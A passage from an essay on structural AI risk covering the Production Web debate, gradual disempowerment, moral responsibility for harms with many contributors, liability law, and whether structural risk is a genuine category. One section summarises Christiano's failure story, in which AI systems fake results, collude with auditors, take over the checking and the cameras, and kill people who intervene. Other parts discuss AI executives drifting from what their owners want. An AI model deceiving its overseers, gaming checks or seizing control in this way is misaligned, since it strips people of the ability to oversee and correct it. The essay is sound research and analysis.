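For example, suppose ten shipping companies use the same harbour, and each has an automated chief executive. Every week the boards review the executives' plans and reject any that would pollute the water. One board drops its reviews to win a contract, and within a year the other nine have done the same. Each executive is following its board's instructions, but their combined pollution is ruining a harbour that all ten companies need. In Critch's similar description of the Production Web, the people who deal with each part are satisfied enough to let it continue, while the web as a whole works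 against human interests.

Christiano would have called these executives misaligned. He considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants. An aligned executive would tell its board that the harbour was dying. With ten such warnings, the boards could ask the port authority to make weekly reviews compulsory for everyone, so none of them would lose a contract.

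Critch and Christiano both accepted that aligned systems could still fail to strike a bargain, but they differed over how often this would happen when the alternative was death. Shulman thought a few governments could prevent it. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced a large part of the world's output, and had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, their leaders would know they were about to die and would have every reason to make a deal.

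Critch was less optimistic. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at around 3 per cent or below. These were personal estimates, and he said both would have been higher three years earlier.

Critch also suggested that the parts of different societies that pursue production might cooperate better than the societies themselves, because "produce more" is a simpler aim to share than a good human life. Christiano questioned this, arguing that if American and Chinese widget makers gave each other their best methods, competition should eliminate them in favor of firms that charged for theirs. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both gained. But firms that care about their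 owners could make the same deal, so this does not explain why indifferent firms would win.

The discussion ended without agreement on how much would be lost by keeping humans in control, or on why production would take priority over everything else owners want. Christiano still thought aligning individual systems was the easiest way to reduce the danger. Critch wanted more researchers to study how AI-equipped companies and countries could bargain and govern one another. He agreed with a reader that the disaster required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that substantially reducing either would make it no longer very plausible.

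### Christiano's own story

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish a failure story he had written some months before. In it, AI systems run factories, investment funds and weapons purchasing. People can no longer understand what the systems are doing, so they judge them by results, such as whether their savings grow and whether their cities survive simulated wars.

Some systems learn to fake these results. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent earnings. People add penalties, more cameras and audits of the auditors, and the frauds stop. But the systems still aim only to make things look good to whoever checks, and other AI systems gradually take over the checking. Eventually machines seize the cameras and data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries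 to intervene.

Competition contributes to this disaster too, because a country that switched off its machines would become militarily irrelevant. But Christiano said that every machine in the story was misaligned, and that none was trying to help people and failing because of how it interacted with the others. The systems fail together because they share a flaw, as employers' screening models can, so a way to correct it would prevent the disaster. Critch would expect such a correction to help, but not to remove the pressure on boards to give up control.

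Christiano did not present the story as his main forecast. He made alignment somewhat harder and society more competent than he expected, partly to show how people could take many sensible precautions and still lose.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more detailed account of how people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another reason is that none of these systems can function without people, which is harder to notice because it has always been true.

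In the American economy, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60 per cent. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so firms have a reason to supply it. If AI systems did the work, wages would no longer support this spending. Firms would also have less reason to train people. A student who expects software to master a profession before she does may decide not to study it, which leaves employers more dependent on the software.

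States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They have invested in schools partly because they needed educated workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but AI could replace them and help the state detect a protest before it began.

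Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it usually disappears with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems could sustain and spread such an ideology, it could survive the ruin of its human followers.

A government might try to replace lost wages by paying everyone an income out of AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem elsewhere. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for money, just as the state was losing its practical reasons to listen to them. Meanwhile, companies could use their growing wealth to push the law and public opinion towards further automation.

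This argument exposes a weakness in Christiano's savings example. A shareholder who has become thousands of times richer is secure only if someone enforces her property rights. Christiano did mention insecure property rights and war as the most obvious ways competition between high and low savers could do harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe how those rights might become insecure even if AI systems obey their owners, because the government that enforces the rights may no longer need the owners.

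People might remain prosperous for a long time while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for people who are still well off but have less and less influence, like the person in the table who saves half her income, becomes 105 times richer and ends up with 1 per cent of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified model in the paper, wages could rise through the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines had taken over every task, in which case workers' pay would give them little warning.

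Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because society could drift away from human interests while every system did what it was told. Like Critch in the discussion of automated boards, they use a narrower sense of "aligned" than Christiano, who would expect a truly aligned adviser to warn its owner about the drift. They reply, in effect, that a warning is of little use to an owner who would lose too much by acting on it alone. They propose measuring the drift, for instance by counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

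### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. He objects that in their scenario all the feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people have adopted, redirected and resisted inventions according to what they thought of them. He borrows historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

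Resistance could begin before the technology is powerful, because people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička argues that the expected arrival of very advanced AI could likewise cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". The transition might then stall, reverse or take different courses in different countries.

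This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, and it applies equally to the Production Web, where opposition comes late and achieves nothing. But Jedlička overstates how much *Gradual Disempowerment* ignores opposition. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and revolution, and give reasons to expect each to weaken. He also doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A country that banned automation after an uprising could still face neighbours that hadn't banned it, and the major social conflict he thinks such scenarios neglect might give governments another reason to automate their armies.

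### Whether the extinction would have an author

No party in the Production Web stands out as primarily accountable. Researchers published the algorithm, competing companies turned it into products, and boards and regulators gradually lost control of the results. The researchers come closest to having started it, but in other variants of the story a different invention starts the process and the ending is the same.

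It is less clear that nobody intended the harm. A system capable of running a mining company would presumably know that people need oxygen. If it kept using up the supply, it would knowingly accept their deaths and so count as an intending party. It would also be misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition, since its developers did not want those deaths. This supports Christiano's view of the story, but the harm would still have no author, because there would be many intending parties and none would be primarily accountable, as with the three hundred unconnected fraudsters who improve the same program.

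Critch could avoid this conclusion if each system had too little information about the economy to predict the total effect. Christiano found it hard to see how all of them could miss a danger this large. The assumption is easier to accept for gradual disempowerment, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies as unintentional and caused by many agents. A program can take over a clerk's job without any information about how governments come to depend on taxpayers.

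The Production Web is structural by the single-change test, because a competitor would replace any firm that withdrew. The flash war doesn't meet that test, since a working detector would have prevented it. But if the test concerns the risk of war instead, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed, a better detector would not remove the risk, because the two countries would still be threatening to annihilate each other.

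Governments are harder to judge. In the variant with automated banks, a small country that kept its strict rules would only have fallen behind. A large country might have stopped the production web early on if most of the companies selling the management software were within its borders. At that stage it would have needed only legislation, not a civil war, but the software was making its citizens richer.

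## Whether many people can cause a harm and none be responsible

In the Production Web scenario, many firms help destroy the farmland and oxygen that people need, and none is primarily accountable. That could mean that all the firms share responsibility, or that none of them is responsible. People can owe compensation or a change of conduct for a harm only if they are at least partly responsible for it, however bad the harm was.

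### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, raised this question about governments. A harmful policy may pass through dozens of offices, where one official gathers the figures, another drafts the text and a third approves the budget. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any of these officials responsible for the result. The usual answers were to blame whoever was in charge or to blame the whole group. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility and proposed judging each official by what she caused and how freely she acted.

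Officials often excuse an action by saying that someone else would have done it if they hadn't. Thompson (2017) replies in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuses one official, it also excuses the colleague who would have replaced her, and so on until nobody is responsible. He takes this as a reason to reject the excuse. But someone who thinks that nobody is responsible for some harms could accept that conclusion, so rejecting the excuse takes a further argument about what counts as a cause.

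The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updated the barriers for machine learning. Many hands is a barrier because many teams and suppliers contribute to a program, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds more people, since developers often start with a model trained by another company, which is itself the work of many people.

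The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. Its developers can dismiss any misdiagnosis as part of the expected 6 per cent, even though somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough. The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The last is ownership without liability. Companies keep their rights over software but use its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the damage it does.

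These barriers mostly hide people who are responsible. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through a borrowed model as a technical problem that engineers can solve. However, better records may not always settle who is responsible. Investigators of the 2010 stock market crash had a log of every trade and still disagree about who was to blame.

### Responsibility voids

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, ask whether there might be no responsible person to find, even with complete information. They call an outcome a responsibility void if it results from several people's actions but none of them is responsible for it.

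On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions. She must have agency, roughly the ability to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Her conduct must have helped cause the outcome. And she must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to it. A sleepwalker who makes a mess lacks agency, and a bank teller who could stop a robbery only by risking her life lacks a reasonable alternative.

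Members of a group can fail different conditions for responsibility. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly sends a patient home. The system lacks moral agency on the standard view, and its developers say they could not have predicted that decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of case a "responsibility gap", a term discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

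But the developers' defence is weaker than it sounds. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Developers who know that their system sometimes sends sick people home can take precautions without knowing which patients it will affect.

### What counts as a causal contribution

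Under the simplest test of causation, a person's action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, give the example of three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger. Any two could have lifted it without the third, so none of the three caused the rescue by the simple test that a person causes an outcome only if it would not have happened without them.

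They prefer a test that lawyers call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough for the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Any two walkers are enough to lift the tree, but one alone is not. Each walker belongs to two such pairs, so all three caused the rescue.

The same reasoning applies to the four companies whose navigation apps each sent 200 cars down a lane with room for 500. Any three of them together sent 600 cars, enough to jam the lane, but any two sent only 400. Each company was therefore a necessary member of a sufficient group of three, so all four caused the jam, although none of them meets the single-change test. The firms that drained the river also cannot avoid responsibility by blaming one another.

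The NESS test is easy to satisfy. Each of the 800 drivers in the lane belongs to some group of 501, so every driver was also a cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends the test for harms involving AI, but warns that being a cause does not make someone blameworthy or liable.

The test can even implicate people who did nothing. If a neighbour forgets to water a plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it also passes the test. Braham and van Hees exclude her by deciding in advance whose conduct to examine, a choice that depends on what people expect of one another. The same judgement distinguishes a highway authority with a duty to manage diversions from a parliament that never passed a law about apps.

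Braham and van Hees also have to exclude people who merely stood ready. Suppose one assassin poisons a man, and another plans to shoot him only if he has not been poisoned. The second assassin's plan guarantees the man's death, so NESS would count it as a cause, though he never fires. They therefore restrict the test to what people actually did. A firm that would have replaced a competitor in the Production Web has not yet contributed anything, and its readiness does not erase the competitor's contribution.

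### A chance to stay out of it

A person can be responsible for an outcome she could not have prevented. Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. The second was certain to fire, so the victim would have died whatever the first did. The first sniper is still responsible, because he could have avoided being one of the causes.

They measure this by an action's "avoidance potential", which is the number of situations in which the action would not be a cause of the outcome, given what the other people might reasonably be expected to do. Somebody who helped to cause the outcome is responsible if she had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential. The first sniper's avoidance potential was zero if he fired and one if he didn't.

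Sometimes no one involved had a better option. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and the station and the café are equally likely. One goes to the station and the other to the café. Both helped cause them to miss each other, but either friend's other choice would have been just as likely to fail, so Braham and van Hees conclude that neither is responsible. This is a real responsibility void, though not a very troubling one.

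When herders share a pasture, each gains by keeping more animals, and together they ruin it by overgrazing. Braham and van Hees prove that somebody must be responsible if each herder had some reasonable way to hold back that would have kept him from being a cause. The proof starts with all the herders, whose animals were enough to ruin the pasture, and removes herders until those left are only just enough to ruin it. Each remaining herder was necessary for that group to ruin the pasture, so each was a cause, and because each could have held back, each is responsible. If every herder belongs to at least one such group, all of them are responsible.

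The word "reasonable" matters here. A herder whose family would starve without his cows does not have to give them all up. A company board in the Production Web might say that slowing down would have ruined the firm. That is a fair defence for cutting a few meetings, but a poor one for knowingly helping to use up the world's oxygen.

The proof also assumes that everyone knows which combinations of actions lead to which outcomes. The best defence for the navigation companies and the employers who share a screening model is therefore that they did not know what the others were doing. That defence weakens once somebody shows them the combined figures.

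### Group decisions that no member supports

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is. He imagines three workers deciding whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They agree to buy it only if a majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device works, and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable.

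| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Supports buying it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each question gets two votes in favour, so the workers lose pay for a device all three oppose. Pettit thinks their families could blame only the group.

Braham and van Hees reply that Pettit has left out whether the workers could reasonably have voted against their own beliefs. If they could, each might have voted no to everything and avoided contributing, so all three are responsible. If they were required to vote honestly, as a panel of experts might be, none had a better alternative and Pettit is right.

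It may be possible to design procedures that never produce a void. But Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of decisions in which no one person can force every outcome, such procedures must allow responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

They illustrate this with a committee choosing between Ben and Alice, who study social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for the appointment of a social choice theorist, but not for the appointment of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man, but not for that of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

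A harm can therefore lack an author without anyone escaping responsibility. If a lender's model turns away good customers, one company may be responsible for poor data, another for selling the model without a warning, and the lender for ignoring complaints. None of the three is primarily accountable for the whole harm.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The cases so far involve thresholds, such as the 501st car, but other harms grow by amounts too small to notice. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's best-known example, which the New Statesman retells, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly increases every victim's pain. No victim can feel the difference that one press makes, but after a thousand presses they are all in agony.

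In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This would explain why the torturers act wrongly, and why two gunmen also act wrongly if they shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed.

Another of Parfit's explanations was that pain can get worse without the victim noticing. If each press adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand victims, it does as much harm in total as torturing one person fully, though the harm is harder to see.

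Four years later, Parfit decided that this explanation was enough. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that his appeal to what people do together had been a mistake. He imagined a torturer's nephew who presses the button once on a holiday, when nobody else is at work. Many people think the nephew does nothing wrong, which suggests that the torturers act wrongly because they act as a group. Parfit disagreed. If the machines were already half-primed, and the nephew did not know whether other torturers or lightning had done it, his press would have the same effect on the victims either way, so Parfit thought the moral objection would be the same too.

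Small effects on large numbers of people are common outside philosophy. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) raised the problem about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, after which many people allegedly suffered slight, imperceptible harms. Pricing software can have similar effects. An increase of 3 cents a litre adds €1.50 to the price of a 50-litre tank, which a driver may never notice, but a station that sells 10,000 litres a day collects an extra €300.

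Parfit's change of mind matters most for overdetermined harms, where one person's restraint would achieve nothing. He came to hold that each gunman should be judged by what that gunman had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder. If holding back requires no sacrifice, a polluter should do so when there is any chance that enough others will too. But if she is certain that they won't, her restraint may only impose a pointless burden.

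Braham and van Hees would hold her responsible anyway, if she had a reasonable way to avoid being a cause. They are assigning responsibility for what happened, whereas Parfit was asking what she ought to have done, so the views can sometimes be combined. But if a company is sure its competitors will jam the lane without it, Braham and van Hees's view gives it a reason to keep its own drivers out, and Parfit's later view may not.

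### Young's forward-looking duty

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for people to blame was often the wrong response. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother whose building is about to be converted into more expensive homes. Sandy needs a flat near her work and can afford very little. She finds one, but it requires three months' rent in advance, which she does not have, so she and her children may become homeless. The landlords and agents treat her decently and follow the normal rules, but many people's decisions together leave her with nowhere to go.

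Young argued that people who contribute to an unjust structure through their ordinary actions are not to blame for it, but share a forward-looking duty to work with others to change it. How much each person should do depends on their power, privileges, interest in change and ability to act with others. For example, a large property company should do more than a tenant, but Sandy should also take part because she has the most to gain.

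The view fits many of the harms that AI might cause gradually. An accountant who uses software for work that a trainee once did has not wronged anyone. But if her whole profession does the same, its members may owe young people another way to enter it.

Martha Nussbaum objected to part of Young's view in her foreword to the book. If someone has a duty to help change a structure and does nothing for ten years, she has failed in that duty, and it seems odd to say that nobody may blame her. If nobody may blame her, the duty is always about the future, and people can neglect it forever without consequence. Nussbaum's objection seems right, but it leaves most of Young's view intact, because people may be to blame for ignoring a structure even if they aren't to blame for having been born into it.

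In practice, a duty shared by millions may move nobody to act. Thompson's remedy for organisations, which he calls design responsibility, is to appoint particular people to watch for flaws in the organisation's structure and to correct them or recommend changes. If the same kind of disaster happens again, everyone will know who should have acted, even if many others contributed. He admits that this solves the problem of many hands by adding more hands.

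The overseers have to be independent enough to criticise the organisation and know it well enough to understand what is going wrong. These requirements conflict because the best information often comes from friends who work there. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had a similar problem because they depended on the company for access.

### Liability without an author

Courts have to decide cases even while philosophers disagree about responsibility, and they often make someone pay without deciding who was most to blame. Porter and colleagues therefore separate legal liability from moral responsibility.

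Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover her whole loss from any one of the parties liable for it. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian because of faults by three companies, and a court sets her damages at £90,000. If two of the companies are bankrupt, the third pays everything. It can claim the others' shares from them, but it bears the risk that they can't pay, not the victim. This rule works well when several parties contribute to a harm, provided that each did something for which the law makes it liable.

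Responsibility is harder to assign when the victim can't identify who harmed her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell said she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Around 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken.

The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it had not made the pills in question. If damages were $1 million, a company with 30 per cent of the market would pay $300,000. A company might pay for an injury it did not cause, but over many cases its payments should roughly match the harm its pills caused.

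Market-share liability could in principle help someone who was harmed by one of several identical AI models and cannot find out which one. But courts have seldom extended it beyond the drug DES, and few AI products are as interchangeable as pills made to one formula. It also does not address a traffic jam to which everyone contributed, which differs from Sindell's case, where one company had made the pills and the court could not identify it.

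Under strict product liability, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim still has to show a defect, which is difficult when the harm comes from products interacting. Each navigation app, for example, found a fast route, as its maker promised.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, revises its rules on defective products and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

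The maker of a finished product is liable if a defective component makes the product defective, and the component's maker can be liable too. An AI developer could not defend itself against an injured customer by saying that someone else made the defective component. Importers and companies that substantially modify a product may also be liable, as may distributors and online platforms in some circumstances. Parties liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

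The directive also helps claimants who face a very complex system. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult. When deciding whether a product is defective, the court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. The second requirement could matter for systems that fail only in combination.

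But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The family of the patient in the delayed ambulance might have a claim if they could show that an app was defective. Commuters who overpaid for coffee and applicants whom every employer rejected would not have one.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped with some of these other harms. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw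 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European applicant with a complaint like the one against Workday therefore has to rely on existing discrimination and data protection law and on national rules about fault.

### Excuses and scapegoats

Describing a harm as structural can protect people who could have prevented it. An article on AIhub makes this point about companies that attribute a failure to the "autonomous nature" of their system, which draws attention away from their own decisions about training and permissions. OpenAI's description of the attack on Hugging Face as a rare confluence of events has the same weakness, because its staff had received warnings.

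Investigators can make this mistake with good intentions. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later said that naming culprits would have split the commission and destroyed its credibility. Thompson accepts that this was understandable, but argues that a report that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for future officials, who need to know which decisions to make differently.

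Blaming individuals can do as much damage. Porter and colleagues warn that the person nearest to an accident, often an operator supervising an AI system, may take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Firing her does not change the system, so the next operator will be no better able to prevent them.

Users can become scapegoats too. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) criticise appeals to save energy by being less polite to chatbots, and companies that respond to the dangers of AI companions by adding a disclaimer. They argue that public debate can only cover so much, so talk of personal virtue crowds out talk of regulation. Their evidence comes mainly from debates about climate change and concerns people with little power over the structure, so it is not a reason to be lenient with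 executives, who can often change the structure themselves.

Both mistakes are easier to avoid if the accusation is specific. Thompson points out that it may be impossible to find an individual who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but quite possible to find one who skipped the usual safety checks on the well. Similarly, a court could punish Sarao for placing fake orders without deciding whether he caused the flash crash, and regulators could introduce price bands without waiting for the court.

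## Whether structural risk is a genuine category or a residual one

A government that wants to fund research on structural risk, or set up an agency to prevent it, needs to know what the work would involve. If price rises, safety races and traffic jams have something important in common, the same experts might learn to prevent all of them, but if they share only the lack of a culprit, an expert on one may know nothing useful about the others.

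People who use the category have been cautious about it. Critch and Russell described their version as partly a hedge against gaps in the rest of their classification. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their work because they expected no single solution to them.

### What a genuine category would need

Suppose a garage sorts breakdowns into flat batteries, punctures and "other". A mechanic can define a flat battery without mentioning punctures. Flat batteries all stop a car in the same way, by failing to turn the starter motor. Two mechanics who test the same battery will usually agree on whether it is flat, and if it is, they know what to do. "Other" might include a snapped key, a mouse nest in the air filter and a tank of the wrong fuel. These faults share no definition or mechanism, and a mechanic who knows only that a car has an "other" fault knows almost nothing about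 how to fix it.

By the same standards, a genuine category of structural risk would need a positive definition, a shared mechanism, agreement among the people who classify cases, and some guidance on remedies. A category can be useful without meeting all of these conditions. Doctors agree about which patients have chest pain, though the cause may be a heart attack or a pulled muscle, and the category is useful because doctors know to check the heart first. Guidance on remedies probably matters most for AI risks too, since people classify risks mainly to reduce them.

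### Structural causes of accidents and misuse

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone define structural causes as incentives that make even competent, well-intentioned people more likely to do harmful things. Such incentives also contribute to accidents and misuse. For example, researchers may release a language model because their reputations depend on publishing, and propagandists may then use it to mass-produce false news. This is misuse, but the propagandists might never have had the model without the pressure to publish.

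Structural risk is hard to define as a separate category. If it includes every risk with a structural cause, it covers much of what people already call accidents and misuse, but limiting it to risks that are neither makes it residual by definition. Clarke and Whittlestone mention a compromise, calling a risk structural when structural causes are especially important to it, but warn that this category would have vague boundaries.

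Clarke later became more doubtful. The post had said that the 2018 Uber crash could be "well-described" as an accident, although incentives contributed to it. A reader objected that the engineers who switched off the emergency braking must have realised this would probably make the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed, and replied that harm can come from malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each harm by what mostly caused it, but Clarke thought "mostly" was unclear and the labels were more confusing than helpful.

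The difficulty arises when a harm needs several causes at once. Suppose a delivery drone drops a parcel on a pedestrian. Its maker had skipped a test to launch before a competitor, a technician had fitted the wrong clip, and a supervisor with a grudge against the company had hidden complaints about loose parcels. The pedestrian would be unhurt if any one of these things had not happened, so there may be no fact about which cause contributed most.

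This is a good argument against making the labels exclusive. But it applies to "accident" and "misuse" as much as to "structural", so it doesn't show that structural risk in particular is residual. A label with vague boundaries can be useful. Many road crashes involve both a drunk driver and a badly designed junction, yet a council can still list the junctions where sober drivers keep crashing.

### What "accident" and "structural" imply about blame

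In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI safety researcher David Krueger objects to dividing existential risks, such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse. He expects unregulated companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently. Calling the result an accident would excuse developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse would imply that they wanted it. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

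A reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested replacing the division into accidents and misuse with a finer scale borrowed from the law. Suppose a factory owner burns waste near a village and the smoke makes people ill. He acts with intent if he wants them ill, and with oblique intent if he only wants to save money but knows the smoke will harm them. He is reckless if he knows it might harm them, and negligent if he doesn't know but should. It is an accident only if nobody could have expected him to know. Krueger expects most of the danger to be in the middle of this scale, which the division into accidents and misuse leaves out.

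Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind work that set structural risks aside, replied that "accident" often suggests blame when a company has released a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and still blame Boeing. By contrast, Shah thought "structural" sounded like an excuse, because it implied that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there might be a rhetorical case against the word "structural". But he still thought the word was often the better description. If people hear that a disaster was an accident, they may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

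Another participant, Steven Byrnes, was puzzled that anyone thought "accident" excused people. He noted that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted a word for any disaster in which an AI system does something its designers never wanted, however negligent they were. But he agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover everything. If two countries at war both use advanced AI to try to win, and the fighting kills everyone, the systems may have done what the generals asked, and neither side may have been a "bad actor".

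The disagreement is partly about connotations, but it also affects which harms belong in the category. Suppose several companies skip safety tests because each fears losing customers to the others, and one of their systems causes a disaster. Krueger would call this structural because of the competitive pressure, even though the companies were reckless. It would not be structural in the sense that worried Shah, because the company that released the system was in the wrong. If two experienced researchers can classify such a central example differently, researchers do not reliably agree on what the category covers.

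If structural risk is defined to require that everyone be blameless, an investigator would also have to settle who was at fault before calling a harm structural, so she could not use the label to find out. It makes more sense to define structural risk by its causes and treat blame as a separate question.

### Kilian's three classes

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a larger social and technical system, including incentives, imbalances of power and chains of events that feed back on themselves. This definition is positive because it does not rely on ruling out other kinds of risk.

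Kilian divides structural risks into three classes. The first two build on Clarke and Whittlestone's distinction between AI risks with structural causes and other risks that AI makes worse. In "antecedent structural causes", something in society leads to a dangerous AI system or a dangerous use of one. For instance, a company in a race may release a misaligned model before testing it properly. He also includes the habit of publishing software openly, which has helped science and industry. But anyone who downloads a fully open model can retrain it to remove its safety restrictions, and the developer can't take it back.

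In "antecedent AI system causes", an AI system changes society or creates a more immediate danger. Kilian's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. He says many people believe it gradually makes users' preferences more predictable and their politics more extreme, but he does not present this as a settled finding.

In "deleterious feedback loops", each step makes the next more likely. His example is unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. He says all sides considered it unthinkable until Germany adopted it in the First World War, which led the others to follow. He fears that autonomous weapons could become acceptable in the same way, as distrust leads each country to match its rivals.

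Kilian admits that sorting cases into these classes is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because society and AI keep influencing each other. He also writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. This supports his call for more attention to structure but weakens the case for a separate category, because a definition that fits most AI risks barely distinguishes them.

### Harms that need changed rules or incentives

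The best argument that structural risk is a genuine category is that some harms continue until somebody changes the rules or incentives that produce them. Suppose four companies sell similar AI models. If only one spends an extra month on safety tests, it loses £20 million in sales to its competitors. If all four do the tests, customers have to wait, and each company loses only £2 million. Each would pay £2 million for a safer product but not £20 million, so none of them tests. A law requiring the tests would help, and all four companies might welcome it. Better advice about testing would not help, because they already know how to test.

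David Johnston made a related point in the discussion of Krueger's post. He wrote that solving the alignment problem seems to deal with accidents but not with structural risk, and that addressing structural risk depends more on working out which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them. In Clarke and Whittlestone's version of the avalanche comparison, it may likewise be easier to move a hiking trail to a gentler slope than to stop every hiker who might set off an avalanche.

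However, the remedy does not cleanly separate structural risks from other risks. If engineers invented a safety test that took only an hour, the four companies would have no reason to skip it, so a technical advance can also solve a problem of incentives. Conversely, laws against fraud work by changing fraudsters' incentives, but nobody therefore calls fraud a structural risk.

Another participant compared AI risks to disasters with guns. Better safety procedures can keep actors from shooting someone with what they thought was a prop, better laws and security might prevent school shootings, and better relations between countries might prevent wars. Krueger allowed that the distinction might help in some very limited contexts, but replied that AI was "highly non-analogous with guns". Even with guns, a change in the law could affect the number of careless accidents as well as murders.

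### Whether the classes share a mechanism

Kilian's first class covers society's influence on AI, the second covers AI's influence on society, and the third covers the feedback loop between them. One could therefore say that all three share a mechanism, in which AI and society shape each other.

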